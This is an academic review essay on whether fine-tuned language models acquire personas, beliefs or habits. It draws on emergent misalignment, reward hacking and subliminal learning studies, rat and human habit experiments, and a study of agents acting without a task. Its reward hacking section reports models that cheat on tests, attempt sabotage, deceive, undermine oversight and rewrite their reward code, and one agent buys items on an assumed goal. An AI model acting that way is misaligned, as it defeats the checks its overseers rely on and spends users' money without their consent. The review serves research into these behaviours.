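### Inoculation prompting

The persona account predicts that bad behaviour should spread less if something in the prompt excuses it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour in each training example, then tested the model without the instruction. Training this way greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The security-class request in Betley's experiment had a similar effect.

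But the method also works for behaviour that has nothing to do with character. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so the gradient is small and puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Unlike the persona account, which applies only to the malice, this explanation also applies to the Spanish.

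Experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing the intended task, fit the persona account better. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. A smaller gradient doesn't obviously explain this, because training still reinforced the cheating. Permission meant that cheating no longer broke a rule, which changed what kind of character would do it.

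The effects of reward hacking vary considerably between experiments. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active. In a 2024 experiment that Schulz and Scheuber discuss, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that the models could exploit for reward. In rare cases, those models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward.

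### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can spread from one model to another in a way that is harder to explain as an inference about character. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to like owls too, even after the researchers had filtered out anything that seemed related to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way. The effect didn't occur when the teacher and student had different base models.

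Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the student still has the starting weights w₀, while a small change δ has given the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are w₀ + δ. For any input x, their outputs differ by about ∇f(x; w₀) · δ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by a positive multiple of

η (∇f(x; w₀) · δ) ∇f(x; w₀)

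The dot product of this step with δ is η (∇f(x; w₀) · δ)², which can't be negative. To this approximation, imitating the teacher on *any* input, including numbers unrelated to owls, either moves the student's weights partly in the teacher's direction or has no effect in that direction.

If the numbers had contained a hidden clue to the teacher's character, a student with a different base model should have been able to pick it up too, since its pretraining would have taught it many of the same characters. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a trait can spread without any inference from what the examples mean. What spreads might still be a stronger persona feature, but the persona account wouldn't then explain why it spreads.

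### Training on one person's reactions

Another weakness of the persona account is that it is easy to choose a character that fits the results after seeing them, since a character who writes insecure code could be malicious, careless or joking. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used a theory of human thought to predict in advance where the effects of training would appear.

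The theory is Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, general rules, coping, memory and explanations of events. Wu and colleagues used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. They then compared three accounts of what a model would learn from immediate thoughts that expressed one of these beliefs:

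| What training installs | Prediction after training on "incapable" |
|---|---|
| An association with the wording | Other kinds of response change in no consistent direction |
| A negative register | Responses expressing all three negative beliefs become more common |
| A belief | Responses expressing "incapable" become more common in particular |

For each of the six beliefs, GPT-4o wrote about 343 first-person replies to questions such as "What went through your mind?" after everyday events. The events and questions were the same for every belief, and at most 1.2% of the replies contained words that named a belief. Wu and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adapter for each belief in each of ten models, which had between 1.7 and 70 billion weights.

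The test used 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. The situations covered eight levels of Beck's theory, such as what a person notices or how they explain an event. The main analysis used the five levels that the training questions didn't cover.

Before training, the models chose each belief on 16.7% of the items on average, as expected with six options. After training, they chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of the items at the untrained levels, an increase of 14 to 24 percentage points. The increase appeared in all ten models and at all five levels.

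A generally negative or positive tone doesn't fully explain this. When a model chose a reply that matched the tone of its training, the reply expressed the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time. Choosing equally among the three beliefs with that tone would have given 33%. The exception was models trained on "unlovable", which chose "worthless" replies even more often than "unlovable" ones. Clinicians also confused these two beliefs more than any other pair of negative beliefs.

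Wu and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events didn't reproduce the effect.
- Removing test items that resembled the training material changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points in the six models they checked.
- Replies that made the belief hard to guess spread to untrained levels in the same proportion as more obvious ones, although their total effect was smaller.
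- The models hadn't become misaligned in Betley's sense. They gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on bad advice.

The size of the increase depended on how the training text presented the reactions. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the increase was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The model learned to predict the sentences about equally well in each case, so the amount learned can't explain the difference.

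They also looked for a common source inside the models. Using only the 12 test items at the trained level, they measured the average change in activations that training had caused, then added this change to an untrained model. At the untrained levels, the largest effects were 30% to 60% of those that training produced. A single direction therefore accounts for only part of the transfer from the trained level to the others.

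### Answering "I don't know"

Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to a multiple-choice test of factual questions. Models trained on "incapable" chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on "capable", although only four of their 343 training replies contained that phrase. Without the extra option, both versions got about the same number of questions right, so the "incapable" models hadn't lost the knowledge. On questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" versions chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often.

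As Wu and colleagues had also predicted, models trained on "worthless" were less likely to state a need of their own. These two effects held in all five sets of models tested. Many other changes, such as expressing less confidence, appeared after training on any of the negative beliefs. Training on "unlovable" had no clear behavioural effect of its own.

Several results fit the belief account less well. The models didn't express a belief more strongly in situations where it was relevant. For example, "incapable" was no more prominent in situations involving achievement. Wu and colleagues also measured how probable each reply was after the neutral prompt "Say something", and subtracted this from its probability in the test situation. After this subtraction, the increase in Llama 3.1 fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the effect was therefore a general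 preference for a certain kind of sentence, regardless of the situation. The subtraction may remove too much, because someone who thinks they are incapable might also mention it unprompted. But a belief should help a person interpret events, and there is little evidence of that here.

Training a model on one belief also made it favour the *opposite* belief over others that shared the opposite's tone. For example, a model trained on "incapable" favoured "capable" over "lovable". Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes follow Beck's three subjects, but it could equally mean that the model learned to talk about competence. Within each kind of training, the models' judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training data, also changed about as much as their judgements about themselves, whereas someone who believes they are incapable doesn't usually think the same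 of everyone else.

The experiment is strong evidence that the models learned neither an association with exact wording nor a purely positive or negative register. It doesn't show whether they acquired a belief about themselves or a more specific register. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses, which is close to the dispositional account, and the models have part of that pattern.

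### The told copy

Wu and colleagues found that a prompt could produce much of the same effect as training. They gave untrained models a prompt describing the belief, sometimes with 8 to 32 of the training examples. With the best prompt for each model, the model chose the belief 7 to 21 percentage points more often. Prompts also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

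Schulz and Scheuber propose a stricter version of this comparison, the "told copy". Researchers take a copy of the model from before training, put the training examples or a description of the training in its context, and give it the same test as the trained model.

If the told copy behaves like the trained model, researchers can't tell a new state created by training from the effect of reading about it. The match doesn't prove that the two have the same cause. If the told copy behaves differently, researchers can conclude that training did something the text alone did not, but only after showing that the copy can use such a description in a separate task, since small models often can't. Even then, a model may process a long list of examples in its context very differently from how gradient descent uses them. Schulz and Scheuber therefore accept that a mismatch is fairly weak evidence.

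A copy of the model that only reads the training material can't rule out the persona account either, because reading and training might both make the model adopt the same character. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two other tests. Researchers can instruct a copy to play the character without showing it the training material and check whether the change is missing, or they can remove the feature associated with the character from the trained model and check whether the change remains. Wang and colleagues did the second kind of test when they subtracted the toxic persona feature, and the result favoured the persona account.

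None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited had run a told copy. Wu and colleagues' prompts are similar, but they always stated or described the belief, and the longer description named some of the patterns that the test measured. A proper told copy would receive all 343 examples and no description. Prompting failed in just two tests, both linked to "incapable" in the 8-billion-weight Qwen 3, where only training made the model give up sooner or choose "I don't know" more often. This model did respond to prompts in other tests, so training probably had an effect in these two that the prompts lacked.

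### Models' reports of their own tendencies

If training selects a character, the model should also describe itself as that character would. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices without labelling the choices as risky in the training data. The models then described themselves as fond of risk. Models trained on insecure code could report that their code was insecure.

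Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained models only to pick one of four numbered responses to everyday situations. One version always picked responses typical of depression, another those typical of paranoia. The models read these responses but learned to write only a number. The researchers then gave them clinical questionnaires and measured the average probability of answers that indicate each condition. These are the results for their Qwen model:

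| Trained to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Negative responses of no particular kind | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |

A preference for certain numbers couldn't easily produce such different results on the two questionnaires. The training also affected ordinary writing. The Llama model trained on healthy choices was most likely to complete "I feel" with "grateful", while the depressive version was most likely to complete it with "tired".

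All these results fit the persona account, but they don't show that a model examines its own tendencies. A character who takes risks would describe themselves that way, so the model can give the same description just by staying in character. Models' self-reports may also be less precise than their behaviour. Wu and colleagues gave two of their models standard rating scales for self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in one's abilities. The scores became more negative or positive in line with the training, but didn't clearly distinguish the three kinds of belief.

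### Where trained tendencies fail to spread

Some trained tendencies depend on superficial details. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers with sinister associations, it gave misaligned answers only to questions formatted like the training data. In another experiment, they included insecure code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase, and the model was misaligned only when the phrase was present. Schulz and Scheuber therefore recommend testing every trained state in formats that the training data didn't use. The persona account can explain these results if the format selects the character, but it then predicts much less about where the effects of training will spread.

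Attempts to install more useful tendencies have sometimes failed. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and persist. One model initially appeared to gain 15.3 percentage points on a programming test, but the test had cut off long answers, which hurt the original model more. With a higher length limit, the trained model scored 8 points lower than the original. It had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", but after being told that an answer was wrong, it corrected the answer only 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training.

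A larger model gave fewer of the required facts after it was trained to answer questions about French cooking, even though its training examples contained the right answers. Sadasivan tested five models with up to about 2.3 billion weights and found no method that improved the intended tendencies without making the answers worse or merely teaching the model to copy a style.

This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that the trained belief had an effect even in their smallest model, which had 1.7 billion weights. The explanation may be that some tendencies require more ability than others. A model needs no new ability to choose "I don't know" more often, but it can't correct a mistake it can't find. A small model might therefore learn to act like a careful character without having the competence that makes carefulness useful.

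Prompts can also override much of what training does. Wu and colleagues trained their models with an instruction to answer as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they removed this instruction or told the models to be a helpful assistant, the effect fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. The 79% of variance that *EigenBench* attributed to prompted personas is further evidence of this. *EigenBench* also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures. Other copies of the model, also in these roles, judged the Martin Luther King persona the kindest and the Lenin and Nietzsche personas the least kind.

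One set of weights can evidently support very different characters, as the persona account predicts, and a short instruction is often enough to switch between them. The remaining 21% of the variance came from the underlying model, but this figure doesn't measure how much training can change a model's values. Developers train most chatbots to be helpful and polite, so the five models in the main comparison were probably similar to begin with. If one of them had been trained on insecure code, the underlying model would presumably have accounted for more of the variance.

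## What is a habit in a human agent?

A model that gives misaligned answers only after a trigger phrase resembles a person who lights a cigarette whenever they have coffee. Both tendencies formed through repetition, and both need a cue. How far the resemblance goes depends on what a human habit is, and philosophers disagree about that, especially about whether acting from habit involves any thought.

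### Aristotle, James, Dewey and Ryle

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Practice produces a *hexis*, a settled state of character. A child may share at first because a parent insists, but with repetition the child comes to enjoy sharing and to choose it. For Aristotle, an act that looks generous shows the virtue of generosity only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and stable state.

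William James thought habit had a physical basis. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he wrote that currents in the nervous system deepen the paths they take, as running water hollows out a channel, so practised movements take less effort and attention. A beginner at the piano has to pick each correct movement from among several wrong ones. With practice, the sensation of each movement sets off the next, and a glance at the notes can start the whole chain.

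The chain of habitual movements also runs when it is useless. James mentions people who take out their own latchkey at a friend's door, and others who go upstairs to dress for dinner, remove one garment after another and end up in bed. He thought that faint sensations guide habitual action and attract attention if something goes wrong, as when a violinist's bow slips, so he didn't consider it entirely unconscious. But it needs little thought, and he valued habit because this leaves the mind free for other work.

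John Dewey, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), defined a habit as an acquired predisposition to certain *ways* of responding. He denied that repetition was essential, since a man with a habit of giving way to anger might express it in a single murderous attack. He also rejected the view that habits are like tools, which sit idle until someone uses them. He wrote that "we are the habit," and took bad habits as his model because a gambler's habit obviously includes a desire to gamble.

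Dewey thought habits are active even when nobody can see them. The habit of walking, for example, affects how a person judges distances while sitting still. Habits also modify one another. Character, for him, was this "interpenetration" of habits, and without it a person would be a bundle of separate reactions. Because he thought habits were active even when unseen, he had reservations about the word "disposition", which suggested to him something inert that needs an outside stimulus. He accepted the word only if it meant a readiness to act that becomes visible once competing habits stop holding it back.

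Dewey also thought that habits shape thought. A man with bad posture who tells himself to stand straight only stands badly in a different way, because his bad posture has shaped his sense of what "straight" feels like. If ideas and purposes depend on habits, habit can't simply be what is left when thought is absent.

Ryle contrasted habits with intelligent capacities, a contrast Dewey resisted. Tsai (2022), in *Habit*, reconstructs Ryle's view from *The Concept of Mind*. Drill produces habits by imposing repetition, while training produces intelligent capacities by developing the learner's judgement. In a mere habit, "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas each performance of an intelligent practice can improve on the last. A smoking habit is a single-track disposition because it shows itself in nearly the same way each time, while a mountain climber's skill is multi-track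 because the climber acts differently on ice, loose rock and wet grass. Tsai concludes that an acquired disposition is a habit if and only if its exercise is repeated, automatic and uniform, so no habit is intelligent.

Nathan Brett offered two counterexamples to this view. A dentist can make a habit of washing carefully between patients, which requires attention. Habits can also adapt, as when people who walk to work by habit adjust their steps to kerbs and pedestrians. Tsai notes that Ryle often wrote of "pure" or "blind" habit, which allows for other kinds. Tsai also distinguishes a habit of *starting* an activity from habits that govern each step of it. The dentist might start washing automatically and then wash with care and skill.

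This distinction fits the dentist better than the walker, whose small adjustments are part of the walking itself. Some of the disagreement is about words, since Dewey's "habit" includes much of what Ryle called skill. But Ryle and Dewey would also predict different behavior from someone with a known habit. We should expect a Rylean habit to produce the same act whenever the cue occurs, and a Deweyan habit to produce acts that vary with the situation but share a manner, perhaps including some the person has never performed before. All four philosophers treat habits as dispositions in the thick sense, stable enough to help predict what someone will do.

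### The devaluation test

Psychologists define a habit much as Ryle did, as a response that a cue triggers directly, regardless of how much the agent now wants the outcome. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action will produce and currently wanting that outcome. Watching a hungry rat press a lever for food doesn't reveal whether the press is a habit or a goal-directed action, because the rat would press in either case.

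Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), separated the two by making the food worthless after training:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The researchers gave some of the rats pellets and then an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two.
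3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The last step has to leave out the food because, if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned from new experience that it led to something disgusting, and even a habit would have weakened. Without pellets, the aversion could reduce pressing only if the rat combined two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. Rats with the aversion did press less, so their pressing had been goal-directed.

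Dickinson and colleagues then found that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Studies of brain damage in rats also suggest that separate systems support goal-directed and habitual control.

An Aristotelian virtue would fail this test for habit. A generous person who lends money to a friend would stop on learning that the friend was gambling it away. The test detects only habits that persist when the person no longer wants the result, so it would classify the lending as goal-directed, even though years of practice had produced the tendency to lend.

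### Three rules for learning

Psychologists have turned these ideas into formulas that say what an animal stores and how experience changes it.

The goal-directed value of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of P(outcome given action) × the outcome's present value. The animal calculates this when it has to choose, so it needs to know what its actions lead to.

**Cached value.** The animal stores one number, Q, for each action in each situation. After acting, it moves Q towards the reward it received:

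Q ← Q + α(reward − Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The animal doesn't store what the reward was, only how good it was.

**Value-free habit strength.** The animal stores a number, H, that depends only on what it does. Each time it performs the action,

H ← H + α(1 − H)

*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a version in which the strength of every action not taken also moves towards 0. With this kind of rule, habit strength rises quickly and then levels off. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that people's reported habits develop in the same way.

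Suppose every press produces a pellet worth 1, Q and H both start at 0, and α is 0.05. After n presses, Q and H both equal 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Illness then lowers the value of a pellet to −1.

| | After 10 presses | After 100 presses | Effect of devaluation, before any further press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed value | 1 | 1 | Falls to −1 |
| Cached value | 0.40 | 0.99 | None |
| Habit strength | 0.40 | 0.99 | None |

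Only the goal-directed value changes at the moment of devaluation. The animal became ill away from the lever, so it had no new experience of pressing that could update Q or H.

To explain why the amount of training matters, a theory also needs a rule for combining goal-directed control with one of the stored numbers. Suppose an animal presses whenever the goal-directed value plus twice the habit strength is above 0, and the goal-directed value after devaluation is −1. An animal that has pressed 10 times then has a total of −1 + 0.80 = −0.20 and stops, while one that has pressed 100 times has a total of −1 + 1.99 = 0.99 and continues.

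The devaluation test can't distinguish cached value (Q) from habit strength (H), because devaluation changes neither. They differ when the pellets are worth less from the start or when the food stops. If each pellet had been worth only 0.5, 100 presses would have brought Q to 0.50, but H would still have reached 0.99. If a rat with 100 rewarded presses made ten more without food, Q would fall to 0.60, while H would rise slightly, to 0.996. On the value-free rule, a habit weakens only when something makes the animal act differently.

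The length of the test also matters, because an animal may learn during it. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) avoided this problem in simulations by stopping all learning after training, then comparing responses with and without devaluation. Any difference then had to come from the changed value of the outcome.

### Five attempts to train habits in people

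In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days to press keys for snacks were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues knew of no other published experiment in which longer training had produced habits in people. Between 2011 and 2016 they made five attempts of their own, the last two of which were replications of Tricomi's:

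| Response | People | Brief training | Extended training | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | Disconnect one of two electrodes |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Remove one of two earpieces |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | Announce that some coins now cost points |
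| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Eat one snack until it is no longer appealing |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Eat one snack until it is no longer appealing |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and extended training didn't reliably make them less sensitive to its value. In the shock experiment, for instance, responses to the cue for the disconnected electrode fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other cue. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. For the coin experiment and both snack experiments, a statistical comparison moderately supported the hypothesis that the amount of training made no difference.

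These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants sometimes kept responding for devalued outcomes, especially snacks, but they did so as much after brief training as after extended training. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people may form habits in such tasks and then override them, because they are paying attention and know what the experimenter wants. Tricomi's participants had trained inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to control their responses. Participants in the new experiments also got a daily reminder that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food.

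The training may also have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment on existing habits, in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. Stale popcorn is a devalued outcome, so the psychological definition predicts this result, including its dependence on a cue. The experiment was less controlled than a laboratory one because the researchers couldn't assign people to years of cinema visits.

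More fundamentally, the devaluation test defines habit by the absence of goal-directed control, so someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or may be bad at using what they know about outcomes. De Wit and colleagues raise this problem with research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients often do worse than other people on devaluation tests, and many researchers have attributed this to overactive habits. Since extra practice doesn't measurably increase habits on the same tests, weak goal-directed control seems a better explanation.

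Incomplete devaluation can also produce a false sign of habit. If eating one bowl of snacks lowers the value of a second bowl from 1 to 0.3, the goal-directed rule still favours pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) argue that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Eder and Dignath (*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, 2019) had earlier reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a particular reward prompts people to work for it. Weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill, left the cue's effect intact, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. Some responses that look independent of their outcome may therefore stop once the outcome becomes bad enough.

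Researchers can also test for habit by changing what an action does rather than the value of its outcome. In one such test, responding now prevents the reward, so a goal-directed person should stop and someone acting from habit should continue. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test also failed to detect habits in people.

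### Reward or repetition?

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that habits are cached values. On their account, the brain relies on either the cached or the goal-directed estimate, whichever is less uncertain. A cached value needs a lot of experience to become reliable, which would explain why habits take over late in training. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that, as in older theories of habit, behaviour based on cached values depends on past rewards and not on current goals.

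Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed instead in "Habits without Values" (2019) that habits depend on repetition alone, and that reward matters only because it leads people to repeat an action. A cached value estimates how good an action is, whereas habit strength in their account depends only on how regularly the person has performed it.

Some evidence from people supports the view that repetition forms habits. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much reward it brought. The more often people chose a response during training, the stronger their habit was in the later test, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people's use of cached values in another task didn't predict their performance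 on a devaluation test. These studies are weaker evidence against Daw's account, because devaluation tests seem to reveal little about habits of any kind.

The two accounts also require different teaching signals in the brain. Cached values are learned from the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, which many dopamine neurons are known to encode. Value-free habits are learned from 1 − H, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) suggested that some dopamine neurons might encode this second difference. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues later found such a signal in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025).

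In one experiment, mice heard a cluster of high or low tones and had to go left or right for a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a brain structure involved in choosing actions. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose after rewards and fell when an expected reward didn't come. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to reward.

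Several results indicate that the signal in the tail was more than a record of movement:

- It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound.
- It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the mouse was making a familiar movement.
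- It didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

The quantity 1 − H behaves this way. In the worked example, it falls from 0.60 after 10 presses to 0.01 after 100, and an unfamiliar cue would return it to 1.

Greenstreet and colleagues also stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side after a sound. This biased the mice towards repeating that choice, while the same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum learned the task more slowly and never became as good at it as other mice. Mice couldn't learn a rewarded task from the action signal alone, because it would reinforce a wrong choice as readily as a right one. In the researchers' model, learning from reward first makes the right choice more common, and the action signal then stabilises it.

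The mouse brain therefore seems to use both kinds of teaching signal, so evidence for value-free learning doesn't rule out cached values. The evidence also doesn't show whether value-free learning or cached values kept Dickinson's overtrained rats pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, because the mice were doing a different task.

Not every dopamine signal that is independent of reward is a sign of habit learning. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in two other parts of the rat striatum tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. Those errors concerned events in the world, and an animal could use that information to plan. The link to habit is stronger in the mice because the signal concerned their own actions, and boosting it made them more likely to repeat those actions.

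## Do trained networks have habits?

Supervised training strengthens responses by much the same formula as the value-free account of habit. In that account, an animal's habit strength H rises in proportion to 1 − H each time it acts. When a network trains on a demonstrated token to which it assigns probability p, gradient descent raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Neither formula includes the value of the outcome. If a training transcript shows a household robot putting a mug in the sink, the network gets the same update whether or not anyone wanted the mug there.

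Habit formation strengthens actions the animal itself takes, whereas supervised training strengthens actions a demonstrator has already chosen. Habit strength is also a separate number for each action in each situation, while training a network on one situation can change what it does in others.

Reward training adjusts the weights to make an attempt more likely, in proportion to how much better it did than comparable attempts. The reward determines which responses become stronger, but the network doesn't have to store what the reward was. If the outcome later loses its value, the weights stay the same until the next update, as a cached value would.

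A learning rule similar to the one that forms habits doesn't necessarily produce a habit. A network can learn a response that depends on a goal stated in its prompt, and that response would change with the goal. To tell whether a response is a habit, researchers have to change the goal and keep everything else the same.

### Acting without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. The models act step by step in a simulated household (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). At each step, the prompt contains the task, the earlier actions and their results, the current observation and the available actions.

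In their first experiment, they replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" and kept the rest of the situation. They told five models to write out their thinking, then either act or ask the user a question. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each model acted:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
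| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

The models generally acted more often when the situation suggested a definite next step. For example, when a model has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In ALFWorld situations like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. The much smaller Qwen3-8B acted at least 87% of the time in both kinds of situation, in all three environments.

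Some models wrote that the task was missing and acted anyway. DeepSeek did so in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, and a second model classified all 920 as depending on the missing details. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, assumed that the user wanted grey curtains because it had just selected grey itself, and bought them.

This is weak evidence of habit. The earlier actions were part of an attempt at a real task, so they are evidence of what that task was, and a person who took over a half-finished job might also continue it. No one had told the models that the result was unwanted, either.

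Carrying on is harder to defend when it leads to failure. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models incomplete or contradictory tasks from the start, and supplied the full task if a model asked about the gap. The models asked nothing in 82% of these episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld was 52%, down from 84% with the full task. It failed 62 episodes that it completed when given the full task, and it didn't ask in 59 of them.

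### When the task changes

The researchers also fine-tuned seven models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on recorded steps from the three environments. They then gave each model a situation from a recording together with a new task that made the recorded next action wrong. If the recording selected blue on a product page, for example, the new task might require red. They checked that the new task was still achievable, and counted how often the model took the recorded action anyway. These are the percentages for four of the models, before fine-tuning and after 800 updates:

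| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. It also rose when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reward, for instance from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. But in nearly every combination, the models avoided the old action more often than they took it.

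Liu and colleagues conclude that the models became less sensitive to the task, but their measure counts only responses to the new task. Fine-tuning should also make the recorded action more common under the original task, where it is correct. For example, the action's rate might rise from 10% to 80% under the original task and from 1% to 14% under the new one. The models would then repeat the action more often under the new task, but the gap between the two tasks would have grown from 9 percentage points to 66. Devaluation experiments avoid this problem by comparing responses for the devalued outcome with responses for one that has kept its value.

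To try to make Qwen3-8B pay attention to its task, the researchers fine-tuned it on examples in which every response began by restating the task. The old actions still became more common as training continued. In one case, the model was at a drawer, holding a phone. It correctly wrote that its task was to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone in the drawer.

### Attention to the task

A transformer's attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues measured these weights on 500 fixed prompts and responses per environment, and averaged them over all layers and attention heads. During fine-tuning, attention from the response tokens to the task fell, while their attention to the current observation rose. In the median combination of model and environment, attention to the task fell in 77% of the heads.

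The paper claims that this "directly shows that training reduces reliance on task descriptions", which is too strong. As the researchers acknowledge elsewhere, later tokens can carry information about the task, so a response can use the task without attending to it directly. The average also weights every head equally, although a few heads might account for most of the task description's influence on the response. Because the team measured attention and persistence on different cases, the results can't show that one caused the other. A better test would restore the original attention to the task and check whether the old action became less common.

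They had some success with a change to the training loss. For each example, they calculated the loss on the recorded response twice, once with the right task and once with a similar but wrong one. The ratio of the second loss to the first, ρ, measures how much the prediction depends on the task. If ρ falls below its value before fine-tuning, ρ₀, training adds a penalty of 0.3 × (ln ρ₀ − ln ρ). For example, if the losses start at 2.0 with the right task and 3.0 with the wrong one, and later fall to 0.5 and 0.6, the ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.2 and the penalty is 0.067.

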